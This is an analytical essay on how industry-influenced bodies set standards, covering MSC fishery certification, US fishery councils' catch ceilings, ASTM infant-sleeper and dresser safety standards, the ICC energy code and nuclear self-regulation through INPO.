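Under the MSC's proposal on monitoring, a high-seas fishery would score 80 if its managers had a policy objective of observing at least 20% of fishing events. Fisheries using pole and line, troll or handline would be exempt. The MSC took the 20% from a review it had commissioned, which found that the international bodies managing high-seas fisheries typically aim for that level already. A fishery that scored below 80 could still be certified on condition that it improved.

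Conservation groups have kept the requirement on shark fins, and the MSC (2025) proposed to tighten it by making fisheries show that their policies work. Fishing interests got more time and seem likely to get the numerical threshold for recovery removed. The rules the conservation groups won do not yet apply to many boats. Under the current timetable, only a fishery whose certificate expires after 1 March 2030 must use version 4 at its next reassessment. A fishery that renews under version 2.01 in 2027 could therefore keep that certificate until 2032, about four years after every fishery was due to be on version 3.

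The MSC is also reconsidering which fisheries must use a set of rules, new in version 3, that gives internationally managed fisheries a route to adopting harvest strategies. The MSC says it still intends the rules to drive progress towards ending overfishing. Tuna fisheries deserve particular attention because conservation groups were already complaining in 2022 about their unmet conditions.

### Whether certifiers read the text leniently

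Outsiders can file a formal objection before a certificate becomes final. *A review of formal objections to Marine Stewardship Council fisheries certifications* (Christian, Ainley and colleagues, 2013) examined the objections from the scheme's first 15 years. WholeFoods Magazine reported that there were 19, of which only one stopped a certification, that of the Faroese mackerel fishery in the north-east Atlantic.

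The fisheries that drew objections made up 12% of those certified but 35% of certified seafood by weight. On average, each produced about four times as much certified seafood as an unchallenged fishery. Campaigners evidently chose their targets carefully, so trivial complaints are unlikely to explain why only one in 19 objections succeeded.

Christian and colleagues concluded that the MSC's principles were too lenient and left too much to the discretion of certifiers and adjudicators. They disclosed that several of them worked for campaign groups, including Greenpeace USA, Oceana and the Antarctic and Southern Ocean Coalition. Jennifer Jacquet, one of the academics among them, went further in *'Sustainable fishing' certification too lenient and discretionary, study finds* (2013), saying that the definition of sustainable had been "repeatedly watered down". The objections can't show that,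 because they concern how certifiers applied the standard to particular fisheries, not how its text changed.

Rejected objections are also uncertain evidence that certifiers read the standard leniently. *Seafood Stewardship in Crisis* (2010), an earlier critique, noted that the adjudicator was a lawyer rather than a scientist, and that the MSC said the procedure was not meant to review the fishery against MSC principles. An objector could therefore have been right about the fish and still lost, so a rejected objection shows neither that the fishery met the standard nor that the certifier was too generous.

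The MSC sent the journal a formal response by Nicolás Gutiérrez and David Agnew, whose title states its main argument, *MSC objection process improves fishery certification assessments* (2013). An objection can lead a certifier to lower a score or add a condition without stopping the certificate, so a count of blocked certificates misses some of what objectors achieve. That is a fair reply to the figure of one in 19, but it doesn't settle whether the original scores were too high. If anything, the need to correct some scores suggests that scores for some unchallenged fisheries needed correcting too.

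A fishery may go unchallenged partly because of the cost of objecting. An objection could cost up to £15,000 until August 2010, when the MSC cut the maximum to £5,000. The 2010 critique argued that certifiers had a financial reason to be lenient, because a reputation for leniency could bring them more work and more income from annual audits. It called this a potential conflict of interest but didn't show that certifiers had acted on it.

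Objections have continued to fail. In October 2024 an independent adjudicator rejected the objections of two conservation groups and recommended that the Alaska salmon fishery keep its certificate, Saving Seafood (2024) reported. One of the groups said that the fishery intercepted millions of salmon on their way south, including fish from populations of conservation concern. Taking part in assessments may also have become harder. The MSC says it heard reports that fewer stakeholders were joining them because the requirements were complex and took more time and money to follow.

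The best evidence that certifiers read the text differently comes from the MSC's own account of version 3. Assessors couldn't agree on what it meant for a fishery to have "minimised" deaths, so they applied the requirement inconsistently. Lugar said that "negligible" had slightly different definitions in different parts of the standard. A fishery that can choose its certifier is likely to benefit from such inconsistency, even if certifiers aren't lenient overall.

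Certifiers have less room to be lenient when they must apply a numerical threshold, such as showing that a turtle population will reach 50% of its natural level, than when they must decide whether fishing hinders recovery. The proposed change to the text could therefore make lenient interpretation easier.

A more direct test would be to have several certifiers score the same fishery and compare the results. In October 2026 the MSC began mock assessments, in which assessors apply the proposals to real fisheries. If assessors score the same fishery separately and the MSC publishes the range of scores, outsiders could see how much a score depends on the choice of certifier.

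### Whether certified stocks are healthier

In 2012 two studies seemed to reach opposite conclusions about certified fish. Both used the maximum sustainable yield, the largest catch a stock can support year after year. A stock must be a certain size to support that catch, and fishing it too hard will eventually shrink it below that size.

In *Evaluation and legal assessment of certified seafood*, Rainer Froese and Alexander Proelss looked up the size of certified stocks and how heavily they were fished. They found no usable information for 11% of the MSC's stocks. Of the rest, they classed 31% as both overfished and subject to continuing overfishing. They counted a stock as overfished if it was smaller than the size that supports the maximum sustainable yield.

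Gutiérrez and colleagues, in *Eco-Label Conveys Reliable Information on Fish Stock Health to Seafood Consumers*, compared 45 certified stocks with 179 uncertified ones.

| Measure | Certified | Uncertified |
|---|---|---|
| Stocks above the size that supports the maximum sustainable yield | 74% | 44% |
| Average growth in stock size over ten years | 46% | 9% |

Much of the disagreement is over the definition of "overfished". Agnew and colleagues replied in 2013 that fisheries bodies do not normally use Froese and Proelss's definition. Fish populations rise and fall naturally, so even a perfectly managed stock will spend some years below its target size. Many managers therefore call a stock overfished only when it falls well below the target, often to half of it. If the target is 100,000 tonnes and the stock is at 85,000, it is overfished by Froese and Proelss's definition but not by one that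 sets the threshold at half the target.

This objection is reasonable for stock size, but less convincing for the 31%, because Froese and Proelss judged that those stocks were also being fished too hard. A stock that is both below its target and fished too hard is unlikely to be having just an ordinary bad year. The two studies' results on size alone are similar, since 26% of the certified stocks in Gutiérrez and colleagues' sample were also not above the target.

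They also agree that certified fish is a better choice than other fish. Froese and Proelss found that healthy, moderately fished stocks were three to four times as common among certified seafood, and they still thought it reasonable to buy certified products. Gutiérrez and colleagues estimated that certified seafood was three to five times less likely to come from harmful fishing. Better stock data won't settle the remaining dispute, which is over whether the MSC's requirements should allow a label that promises sustainability to cover any stock that is below its target and still under heavy fishing pressure.

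Agnew and Gutiérrez had a stake in the answer, since both gave the MSC as their employer in *The MSC experience* (Agnew, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2014), submitted in January 2013. But critics of the scheme would find it hard to dismiss the favourable comparison on those grounds, because Froese and Proelss's own figures support it.

#### Sorting fisheries or changing them

As with other voluntary labels, well-run fisheries may simply be more likely to apply and pass. In 2012 most certificates were only a few years old, so much of the growth over the previous decade must have happened before certification.

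Gutiérrez and colleagues partly addressed this by using the MSC's confidential pre-assessments, in which a fishery learns how it would probably score. On average, fisheries that were later certified took fish at 67% of the rate that gives the maximum sustainable yield, compared with 92% for those that stopped after the pre-assessment. This comparison is closer because both groups were interested in the label, but some fisheries presumably stopped because they had learned that they would fail. The result shows that the test distinguishes better fisheries from worse ones, which is useful to a shopper, but not that it improves them.

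Certified stocks can also look better because troubled fisheries lose their certificates. Suppose ten fisheries with healthy stocks hold certificates, then two of the stocks decline and their fisheries lose certification. A researcher who looks only at the remaining eight will find that every certified stock is healthy, although a fifth of the originally certified stocks declined. A fair test would follow every fishery that ever held a certificate.

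Certified fisheries for mackerel, Atlanto-Scandian herring and blue whiting in the north-east Atlantic, three of Europe's largest stocks, lost their certificates because governments couldn't agree on how to share the catch, and their boats together caught too much. MSC's *Makrele, Altanto-Skandischer Hering und Blauer Wittling unter doppeltem Druck durch Überfischung* (2026) used new data from the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea, which advises governments on catches. Over ten years, boats caught more than 7.2 million tonnes of the three species beyond what the council advised. Mackerel catches averaged 32% above the advice.

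Mackerel has recovered slightly but remains close to a critical limit. Herring catches have moved closer to the advised level. Blue whiting is healthy, although boats still take too much of it. Certificates don't match the size of a stock exactly, because a fishery can lose its certificate through bad management while its fish are still plentiful.

These losses are evidence against the claim that the MSC will certify anything. They also show that the label has little influence when the governments that set the catch disagree. Losing the label gave fishing companies a reason to press their governments for a deal, but in September 2026 the MSC was still calling on those governments to reach one.

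### Buyers and campaigners who draw the line elsewhere

About 20% of the world's wild-caught seafood by volume now comes from fisheries engaged in the MSC programme, according to MSC's *A Decade of Change* (2026). Some people who buy or recommend fish do not accept the MSC's judgement as final.

Seafood Watch, an American programme that rates seafood green, yellow or red, compared the MSC's method with its own criteria. Its *Marine Stewardship Council* accepted the label as assurance of at least a yellow rating, "Good Alternative", where there were enough data to score the target stock in the standard way. Seafood Watch thought some certified fisheries would do better than yellow but didn't assume that all would, so a shopper who wants only green-rated fish can't rely on the MSC label alone.

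Other seafood labels have weaker, or at least different, requirements. Froese and Proelss also examined Friend of the Sea, a rival label, and found no usable information on the state of 53% of its stocks, compared with 11% of the MSC's. In 2012 most of Alaska's large salmon processors dropped the MSC label in favour of a scheme set up by the state's seafood marketing agency. Walmart, which had asked its suppliers for MSC certification, later changed its policy to allow alternatives. Alaska salmon has since returned to the MSC, but the episode helps to explain why Lugar worried about fisheries leaving. As in Fischer and Lyon's model, an easier alternative limits how demanding the stricter label can be.

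Frank Wijen and Mireille Chiroleu-Assouline argue in *Controversy Over Voluntary Environmental Standards* (2019) that the long dispute over the MSC has mostly helped sustainability. The shark fin rule fits their argument well. Campaigners had asked for it as a condition of certification, and the MSC adopted it without exceptions, though the same text disappointed them in many other ways. The MSC also cut its objection fee by two-thirds in the same year that critics were calling the scheme a stewardship in crisis, but the timing alone doesn't prove that the criticism led to the cut.

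But Wijen and Chiroleu-Assouline published before version 3, and fishing companies have since shown that they can create controversy too. The companies' complaints exposed some rules that nobody could apply, which should make version 4 more workable. The complaints also delayed, by years, rules that fisheries could have followed. Many certified boats could have landed their sharks with the fins attached in 2023, but some may not have to until the 2030s.

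## Fishery councils before and after scientists set the ceiling

No outside body sets a minimum that the MSC's standard must meet, but in 2006 Congress set a minimum for the eight regional councils that cover American federal waters. Fishing interests hold most of the appointed seats on those councils.

Congress created the councils in 1976 through the law now called the Magnuson-Stevens Act, which was mainly meant to get foreign fleets out of American waters. Eagle, Newkirk and Thompson (2003), in *Taking Stock of the Regional Fishery Management Councils*, found only a handful of references to the councils in the Act's 1,200-page legislative history. Each council writes the management plans for its region, which cover how much fish people may catch and who may catch it. NOAA Fisheries, the federal agency for marine fish, reviews the plans and puts them into effect.

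State governors nominate candidates for nearly all the appointed seats, and the Secretary of Commerce chooses among them. State fisheries officials and a NOAA Fisheries administrator also vote, but appointed members held a majority on every council in 2003. *Membership of the eight Regional Fishery Management Councils in the United States* (Okey, 2003) classifies the appointed members between 1990 and 2001 by the interests they came from. The 2023 figures come from NOAA Fisheries' *2023 Report to Congress on the Regional Fishery Management Councils* (2024).

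| Share of appointed seats | Commercial fishing | Recreational fishing | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–2001 | 49% | 33% | 17% |
| 2023 | 39% | 39% | 22% |

Anglers have gained seats from commercial fishers, but the two groups together still hold 78% of the appointed seats, down from 82%. The rest go to people such as marine scientists, former state managers and conservationists. The Act requires the Secretary to balance commercial and recreational fishing as far as practicable, but Eagle and colleagues found no similar requirement for conservation or the general public.

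The conflict-of-interest rules are loose. A council member generally has to sit out a vote only if it would affect a disclosed financial interest that exceeds 10% of the catch, the processing or the boats concerned. A member whose boats land 5% of the catch can therefore normally vote on the catch limit. In 2023, only one council member in the country stood aside from a vote, and he did so because his company had a contract to collect fishery data.

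### Why councils used to raise the total

Eagle and colleagues, whose study the Pew Charitable Trusts sponsored, thought the councils' main problem was that they had to both limit the total catch and divide it among people who all wanted more. A council could make the division easier by raising the total.

The law already required councils to prevent overfishing and use the best available science, but scientists usually gave them a range. If the largest sustainable catch was probably between 10 and 25 million pounds, a council could choose 25 million and still say it had followed the science.

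The Gulf of Mexico council used this freedom when it set quotas for king mackerel. Between 1985 and 1996, it set the quota above the top of the scientists' range in five years, and at or below the middle in only two. The reported catch was higher still, exceeding the top of the range in every year except 1989, one of the two years with a cautious quota.

The North Pacific council, which manages the waters off Alaska, operated under the same law but rarely, if ever, set a limit above the scientists' recommendation. In 2002, none of its major stocks was known to be subject to overfishing, compared with more than 35% of the major stocks with known status in five other regions.

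The council's membership doesn't explain this record. In 2003 it had no member from an environmental organisation, though at least one member was active in a local conservation group. In 2023 six of its seven appointed members came from commercial fishing, the highest share on any council.

Eagle and colleagues suggest that the council off Alaska may have kept strict limits partly out of habit. Foreign fleets dominated fishing there until the late 1980s, so the limits met no domestic opposition, and the council kept them when American boats took over. It also required independent observers on all boats longer than 60 feet. Its record may look better than it was, because for 42% of its major stocks, nobody knew whether they were overfished.

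### How the ceiling works

Reformers wanted to make the North Pacific council's practice compulsory. E Magazine's *Regional Councils* described a draft bill by Representative Nick Rahall under which scientists would set the allowable catch and a council with broader membership would only divide it. The 2006 amendment to the Magnuson-Stevens Act let scientists set the ceiling but left the councils' membership much as it was. Each council must set annual catch limits no higher than the level recommended by its scientific committee or peer review process, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Regional Fishery Management Councils* (2026).

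Suppose, using invented figures, that a fish stock can support a catch of 1,000 tonnes a year and the scientific committee recommends that amount. Commercial boats want 550 tonnes, charter boats 350 and private anglers 250, for a total of 1,150.

| Council's choice | Commercial | Charter | Anglers | Total | Legal since 2006? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give everyone what they want | 550 | 350 | 250 | 1,150 | No |
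| Spread the cuts | 480 | 300 | 220 | 1,000 | Yes |
| Cut only the commercial boats | 400 | 350 | 250 | 1,000 | Yes |
| Leave a safety margin | 430 | 270 | 200 | 900 | Yes |

Before the amendment, the council could have chosen the first row and avoided an argument. If the stock grows by 1,000 tonnes a year, an annual catch of 1,150 tonnes shrinks it by 150 tonnes a year, or 1,500 tonnes over ten years. The loss would be greater if the smaller stock also grew more slowly.

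A lower catch limit is stricter, so the ceiling on the catch sets a binding minimum level of strictness. In the earlier bargaining example, a newcomer who wanted a weak standard could lower the strictest level that everyone would accept. If a fourth group now joins the council and asks for 200 tonnes, the argument over shares gets worse, but the total still cannot go above 1,000 tonnes.

### Overfishing fell more clearly than stocks recovered

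American officials keep one list of fish stocks subject to overfishing and another of stocks that are overfished. A stock is subject to overfishing if people catch it faster than the rate that gives the maximum sustainable yield. It is overfished if its population is so small that it may no longer be able to support that yield. The first list is a more direct test of catch limits, because a depleted stock can take decades to recover even after overfishing stops.

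The 2002 figures in the table come from Eagle and colleagues. Later figures come from New Hampshire Public Radio's *U.S. Says Number of Overfished Fish Stocks at All-Time Low* (2018), the Global Seafood Alliance's *Report highlights successful fisheries management in U.S. waters*, National Fisherman's *NOAA's 2023 Status of Stocks highlights successful management* and NOAA Fisheries' *Status of Stocks 2024*. The 2025 figures come from Ocean Conservancy's *Drifting Off Course* (2026), a campaign group's report that relays official numbers. Percentages are of stocks with a known status.

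| Year | Subject to overfishing | Overfished | Rebuilt since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 66 (24%) | 86 (36%) | |
| 2017 | 30 (9%) | 35 | |
| 2022 | 24 (7%) | 48 (19%) | 49 |
| 2023 | 21 (6%) | 47 (18%) | 50 |
| 2024 | 23 (6%) | 42 (16%) | 51 |
| 2025 | | 42 | 52 |

The number of stocks subject to overfishing fell by about two-thirds between 2002 and 2024, to 23. The percentage of assessed stocks subject to overfishing also fell, partly because newly assessed healthy stocks raised the total. Officials knew the status of 274 stocks in 2002 and 372 in 2024. Most of the fall in the percentage would have happened without those additions, since 23 stocks are only 8% of 274.

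Rebuilding has been less impressive. More stocks were overfished in 2025 than in 2017, and only three stocks joined the rebuilt list between 2022 and 2025. Ocean Conservancy cites a NOAA analysis in which 65% of the stocks in rebuilding plans had flat or falling populations. A limit on this year's catch can't repair a damaged spawning ground or quickly replace fish caught decades ago.

The lists are also an imperfect measure. The councils write the management plans, which must contain the criteria for calling a stock overfished or subject to overfishing. Changes in those criteria can move a stock onto or off a list even if the stock itself hasn't changed. One of the stocks that officials counted as rebuilt in 2022 qualified because its reference points changed, and western Atlantic sailfish joined the overfished list in 2024 after scientists adopted a more cautious threshold. The set of stocks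 that the government manages has also changed, from 932 stocks in 2002 to 522 stocks or groups of stocks in 2024.

### Was the ceiling the cause?

The fall in overfishing fits what reformers expected of the ceiling, but figures from 2002 and 2017 can't show how much of it came after the 2006 amendment. A 1996 amendment had already required councils to rebuild overfished stocks as quickly as possible, normally within ten years. Some of the improvement may have come from those rebuilding plans, which would have cut catches even without the ceiling.

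Councils can also limit who may fish, or give a boat owner or community a fixed share of the total catch. Someone with a secure share has less reason to race other boats for fish and more reason to care about next year's stock. Better surveys and assessments changed what officials knew. According to NOAA Fisheries, habitat damage, pollution, climate change and disease also affect fish populations.

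A change in membership does not explain the national improvement well, because fishing interests held about four-fifths of the appointed seats both before and after the 2006 ceiling. Together with the North Pacific council's record, this is fairly good evidence that a body dominated by the people it regulates can work within strict limits. The evidence that the ceiling caused the improvement is weaker. A better test would compare, year by year, the councils that already followed scientific advice with those that the amendment forced to change, and would account for when each council introduced rebuilding plans and fixed shares.

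### Pressure moves to the scientists

If the council can't go above the scientists' number, anyone who wants a bigger catch has a reason to try to raise that number. In the invented example, persuading the committee to recommend 1,100 tonnes would legally give the users most of the extra fish they wanted.

The councils are only partly separate from their scientists, because each council appoints its own scientific committee. This gives a council an indirect way to influence the ceiling, though it doesn't show that any council has chosen lenient scientists. Committee members are government employees, academics or independent experts. They must disclose their financial interests, but the Act's voting restrictions don't apply to them. Even so, members of the Pacific council's committee stood aside 13 times in 2023, each time because they had worked on the analysis under review or supervised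 people who had.

Eagle and colleagues had proposed a cleaner division, in which a national body with its own scientists would set the conservation limits and the councils would only share out the fish. Councils would have found it harder to choose their advisers, but the lobbying would have moved to Washington rather than stopped.

A shortage of data weakens the ceiling in a different way. At the end of 2024, officials didn't know whether 259 of the 522 stocks or groups were overfished. Ocean Conservancy reports that NOAA Fisheries has lost nearly 550 of its roughly 3,000 employees since early 2025, many of them career scientists. The Council Coordination Committee (2025), made up of the leaders of the eight councils, told a member of Congress in a letter that cuts at NOAA had already affected the councils' ability to manage fisheries sustainably. Uncertainty should lead scientists to recommend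 smaller catches, but it also makes it easier for fishing groups to argue that the recommendation is too low.

Even a sound limit works only if officials enforce it. About 91% of stocks stayed within their annual catch limits in 2024. Ocean Conservancy says that delays at NOAA have left some fishing seasons open too long, and warns that special permits under consideration for South Atlantic red snapper could allow catches far above the limit. The public may also learn of problems late, since the official stock report for 2024, normally due in spring, had not been published when Ocean Conservancy's *Recent Trends Impacting U.S. Fisheries and American Seafood* (2025) came out at the end of October.

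Officials can also remove a stock from federal management. On the West Coast, 35 groundfish stocks are leaving, and another 18 are moving to a category with few or no safeguards. This may be sensible for some stocks, since NOAA Fisheries and the councils have limited time and money. But a stock that leaves federal management also leaves the federal lists, so the national figures could improve while its population declines.

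### Ministers and international commissions

Catch limits can rise even when fishing interests have no seats on the body that sets them. In the European Union, fishermen are only consulted and fisheries ministers make the decisions, but the ministers have still set many catch limits above scientific advice. They face much the same temptation as an American council did before 2006, because agreeing to a larger total is easier for a minister than going home with a smaller national quota.

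International negotiations add another difficulty, because governments generally have to reach consensus but can still fish if they fail to. In the dispute between the EU and other parties over north-east Atlantic mackerel, for example, catches averaged 32% above scientific advice over ten years.

Catches can go this far over the advice even if every government accepts it. Suppose scientists advise a catch of 100,000 tonnes, and four governments accept that total but claim shares of 40%, 35%, 30% and 27%. If each sets its quota by the share it claims, their boats will catch 132,000 tonnes. An American council that divided its catch this way would break the law, because its catch limit applies to the total.

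Consensus sometimes works. Pacific bluefin tuna had fallen to historically low levels in 2009, and governments then agreed to large cuts in the catch through international fisheries commissions, even though the same governments had to agree on both the safe catch and how to divide it. The stock recovered a decade ahead of schedule, according to NOAA Fisheries.

These comparisons are loose, since the fish, laws and enforcement differ. But fishermen on the Gulf council and ministers in Europe both exceeded scientific advice when they were free to do so, which suggests that taking away the industry's votes would not be enough. The American ceiling prevents councils from settling disputes over shares by raising the total catch. This works only where scientists can defensibly estimate the safe catch and someone counts what the boats land.

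## Case histories of safety committees, mixed and industry-only

The American committees that write safety standards for consumer products rarely face an outside limit like the one scientists set on catches. They rely mainly on a rule about how seats are divided to keep one side from dominating.

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits private bodies that write national standards, and its Essential Requirements set their rules. Each body sorts the voting members of a committee into interest categories, such as manufacturers, users and government. According to ANSI (2021), a committee has historically counted as balanced if no category holds more than a third of the seats when the committee writes safety standards, or a majority when it writes other standards.

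In practice, the one-third limit is a guideline. ULSE (2025), a safety standards organisation, sets its limit at 50% and aims for 33%. ASTM International, whose voluntary standards cover thousands of consumer products, also limits manufacturers to 50%.

### Who counts as a manufacturer

The rule caps each interest category at a third of the seats, so much depends on how a body draws the categories. ANSI lets them vary with the subject of the standard. For a document on safety indicators in oil refineries, a notice from ANSI lists three: operator-owners; manufacturers and service suppliers; and general interest. Refinery owners and their suppliers could therefore hold two-thirds of the seats. For a standard on cooking appliances in boats, ANSI (2025) lists six categories, including boat manufacturers, accessory manufacturers and trade associations. Those three could fill every seat with a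 third each. Real committees may be more varied than the rule requires.

*Infant Deaths in Inclined Sleepers* (2021), by the House Committee on Oversight and Reform, describes a similar gap in ASTM's 50% limit. The limit covers only employees of the companies that make the product, not consultants and testing laboratories, which may depend on those companies for work.

The work can be very unequal even when seats are divided fairly. Suppose a committee has four members each from manufacturers, laboratories and consumer groups. If each manufacturer's engineer spends 200 hours a year on the standard, each laboratory member 60 and each consumer representative 20, the manufacturers put in 71% of the hours with a third of the votes. They will probably write most of the drafts and propose most of the tests.

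Money explains part of this. In its training slides, ANSI (2025) encourages standards bodies to recruit consumers, who know how people use and misuse products at home. ANSI doesn't require the bodies to pay consumers' costs, though some do, and ANSI has a fund that helps cover them.

### A limit that matched the product

In October 2009 Fisher-Price, owned by the toymaker Mattel, began selling the Rock 'n Play Sleeper. It held a baby on its back at a 30-degree angle, and Fisher-Price marketed it for overnight sleep. Pediatricians advised parents to put babies to sleep flat on their backs on a firm surface.

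In 2010, the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) proposed limiting the incline of infant sleep products to five degrees. Fisher-Price asked for a change to accommodate its design, arguing that some parents reasonably wanted an inclined position. The CPSC then left inclined sleepers out of its mandatory rule and told Fisher-Price that they belonged in an ASTM standard, and a Fisher-Price engineer led the committee that wrote that standard.

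| Year | Document | Steepest angle allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | CPSC proposal | 5° |
| 2015 | ASTM standard | 30° |
| 2017 | CPSC proposal to make the ASTM standard law | 30° |
| 2019 | CPSC proposal after the recall | 10° |

The ASTM limit matched the angle of the Rock 'n Play and was six times what the CPSC had first proposed. CPSC officials told the House committee's staff that ASTM had no written rationale for the limit. In early discussions, participants had started from a 45-degree limit for car seats and subtracted some degrees as a "safety factor". Yet a medical journal had published a warning in 2006 that babies who slept in car seats could suffer life-threatening breathing problems.

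Fisher-Price learned of a death in the sleeper in 2012, and by early 2018 CPSC staff had counted 15. The agency then hired Erin Mannen, a biomechanics researcher, to study whether babies in inclined products were more likely to roll over and suffocate. Her team concluded in September 2019 that none of the products it had evaluated was safe for infant sleep. Babies who rolled onto their stomachs in these products had to work harder to keep their airways clear, so they tired sooner.

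The study cost $248,000, less than 1% of the Rock 'n Play's 2017 global sales. Neither the manufacturers nor the CPSC had commissioned a similar study in the product's first nine years. ASTM invites medical professionals to take part but doesn't require a committee to include any. Pooling members' knowledge, the theoretical advantage of mixed groups, is unreliable when no member has to have the relevant knowledge or pay for research to get it.

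Fisher-Price recalled the sleeper on 12 April 2019, days after the magazine Consumer Reports said it would publish death figures that the CPSC had sent it by mistake. The company had sold 4.7 million of the sleepers, and more than 50 babies had died in them over ten years. At the time of the recall, the ASTM committee was voting on a new warning label about babies rolling over. Consumer Reports argued that inclined sleep products shouldn't be on the market at all.

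The weak standard also seems to have done harm by letting another manufacturer, Dorel, skip expert advice it might otherwise have had to seek. Dorel told the House committee that it had consulted no doctor or scientist about its sleepers, because it designed products to ASTM's specifications and relied on the expertise behind them.

The House committee's staff wrote its report to support stronger powers for the CPSC. Fisher-Price reasonably replied, as Good Morning America reported, that the sleeper met every applicable standard and that the CPSC itself had proposed in 2017 to write the 30-degree limit into federal law. So a public agency didn't catch the error either, but it was relying on the standards committee's number, and the agency's own earlier figure had been much stricter.

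The CPSC approved a mandatory rule for infant sleep products in June 2021 (Consumer Reports, *Letter to House Oversight Committee on Fisher-Price*, 2021). The rule took effect on 23 June 2022, according to the House Committee on Oversight and Reform (2022), about ten years after Fisher-Price heard of the first death.

### Dressers that tip over

A chest of drawers can fall on a child who climbs its open drawers. ASTM has a voluntary standard for such furniture, F2057. In November 2022 the CPSC published its own mandatory rule, due to take effect on 24 May 2023. According to the law firm BCLP's summary, *CPSC publishes new mandatory standard for clothing storage units*, the rule would have significantly changed how manufacturers test and label their products.

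Congress then gave the committee another chance. President Biden signed the STURDY Act on 29 December 2022, according to Home News Now's *CPSC* (2023). Under the Act, the CPSC could adopt ASTM's standard in place of its own rule, but only if the standard met certain requirements for protecting children up to 72 months old. CPSC lists three:

- a stability test on carpet
- stability tests with loaded drawers and with several drawers open
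- tests that simulate children of up to 60 pounds (27 kg) interacting with the furniture

These conditions are substantive, and they resemble a child's bedroom more closely than a test of an empty dresser on a hard floor would.

ASTM published a revised edition, F2057-23, in February 2023, less than two months after the Act became law. The CPSC voted 3–1 to adopt it on 19 April, and its rule covers furniture made after 1 September 2023. The CPSC's *Safety Standard for Clothing Storage Units* (2023), the formal notice of the decision, replaces the agency's own rule of November 2022 with the revised standard.

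In *Statement of Chair Alexander Hoehn-Saric on the Commission's Favorable Determination*, the CPSC chair gave most of the credit to parents whose children had died, calling the vote the culmination of decades of work that they had led (Hoehn-Saric, 2023). Committee members can hardly have drafted the whole revision in two months, so they had presumably done much of the work earlier. The approaching rule and the Act seem to have given them a reason to finish and set a minimum that nobody could bargain away.

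The revised standard meets the requirements that Congress set. It may still be weaker than the rule it replaced, given that the only commissioner to vote against it, Richard Trumka Jr., first offered 11 proposals and his colleagues rejected them all. AHFA, a furniture trade association, called the proposals an effort to defeat or delay the decision, and called the vote welcome news for industry, parents and children (*CPSC Adopts ASTM F2057-23 As Mandatory Federal Standard*). Manufacturers evidently preferred ASTM's version, perhaps because they found it easier to meet, or perhaps just because they already knew its tests and labels.

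### How the threat of a law changes the bargaining

In the earlier bargaining example, five parties preferred levels of 3, 4, 5, 7 and 8, and the level was 0 if talks failed. Suppose instead that an agency might impose a level of 7 if talks failed. Each party judges failure by how far, on average, the resulting level would be from the one it prefers.

| Chance that the agency imposes 7 | Result under unanimity |
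|---|---|
| None | 3 to just under 6 |
| 50% | 3.5 to 6.5 |
| 75% | 5.25 to 6.75 |
| 90% | 6.3 to 6.9 |
| Certain | 7 |

When the threat is 50% likely, failure leaves the parties at 3 and 7 each an average of 3.5 from their preferred levels. The party at 3 will therefore accept anything up to 6.5, and the party at 7 will refuse anything below 3.5. As the threat becomes more likely, the bottom of the range rises much faster than the top. Here the threat mainly lets the strict parties turn down a weak standard, and does less to persuade the laxest party to accept a stricter one.

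The two product cases fit this pattern. With sleepers, the CPSC gave up its five-degree limit before the ASTM committee started work, so anyone who wanted a lower angle had no agency limit to rely on. With dressers, the agency had already published its rule and set an effective date, but the STURDY Act let manufacturers avoid that rule by satisfying only the Act's minimum. A legislature that offers to accept a committee's standard therefore needs to set the minimum carefully, because the party that wants the weakest standard will aim for it.

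The threat of regulation can also fade. When political opposition blocked American regulation of coal ash, the waste from coal-fired power stations, electric utilities relied on their own voluntary plan and the Environmental Protection Agency reduced its involvement. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee failed and released more than a billion gallons of the waste. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling cited the episode as a warning against letting voluntary rules replace public ones.

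### When builders joined the vote on energy

The International Code Council, a private body, publishes the International Energy Conservation Code, a template that American states and cities can adopt as their rules for new buildings. Until 2021, anyone could propose a change, and companies argued their case at hearings, but only government representatives could vote on the final text. The Council's reason, quoted by IMT, a non-profit that works on building efficiency, was that these officials had "no vested financial interest".

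The officials' vote didn't reliably produce a strict code. Two successive editions improved efficiency by only about 1%, according to BuildingGreen. In response, cities organised their officials to take part in the 2019 vote on the next edition. The measures that passed improved efficiency by up to 14%. S&P Global reported that the New Buildings Institute, a non-profit, put the gain at 10% or more. Neither figure is an official government estimate, but both are much larger than the gains in the earlier editions, which were made under the same voting rule but with fewer officials voting.

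In February 2020 the builders' national association asked the Council to recheck whether many of the voters were eligible, and to reject two of the proposals (NAHB 2020). The challenge to the voters failed. Builders and industry groups also appealed against 21 proposals, of which 17 survived, according to NRDC's *At Long Last, a Truly Final 2021 Energy Code*. The Council's board struck out others, including a requirement that homes be built so that owners could easily replace gas appliances with electric ones.

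On 3 March 2021 the board went further and ended government officials' final vote on the model energy code. Boyce (2021), in *ICC Eliminates Governmental Voting in Model Energy Code*, wrote that the public had three weeks over the winter holidays to comment. ENR reported that the Council still received 207 comments, three-quarters of them against the change. Home builders, energy interests and manufacturers supported the change.

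Committees chosen by the board now decide the text under a consensus procedure. They include code officials, industry groups and some clean-energy advocates, and government members are a minority. Port (2021) warned that major provisions could now depend on who came to a particular meeting, whereas officials previously had weeks to vote online.

The 2024 edition, the first from the new committees, doesn't clearly support critics' prediction that the committees would weaken the code. Minimum requirements on electric appliances, rooftop solar panels and car charging had enough committee support to be included, but on 20 March 2024 the board ruled that they didn't belong in the main body of the code (S&P Global). Much the same happened with the previous edition, when officials voted for measures to move buildings towards electricity and the board removed them. The board may therefore matter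 more than the make-up of the committees, which it also appoints.

Percentage gains are a useful measure of stringency because they reduce hundreds of clauses to one number. They don't measure safety, since a building can use little energy and still have poor fire exits. They also depend on the previous edition. If one edition cuts energy use by 10% and the next cuts it by another 5%, the second committee looks half as ambitious, though it may have faced a harder task. A home built to the second edition still uses 14.5% less energy than one built before both.

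One procedural change in one code is weak evidence. Energy prices, technology and climate policy were also changing, and the cities' 2019 campaign had made the last edition under the old rule unusual. A fairer test would compare several editions from before the change with several from after it, using the same method to estimate savings for all of them.

### Nuclear operators who grade each other

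Companies also write safety rules without outside participants, as AI companies do with their safety policies. American nuclear utilities did so through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they founded in December 1979, nine months after a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down. Its board consists of senior industry executives, mainly chief executives. The National Commission, which considered INPO as a model for oil drilling, described how INPO worked around 2010.

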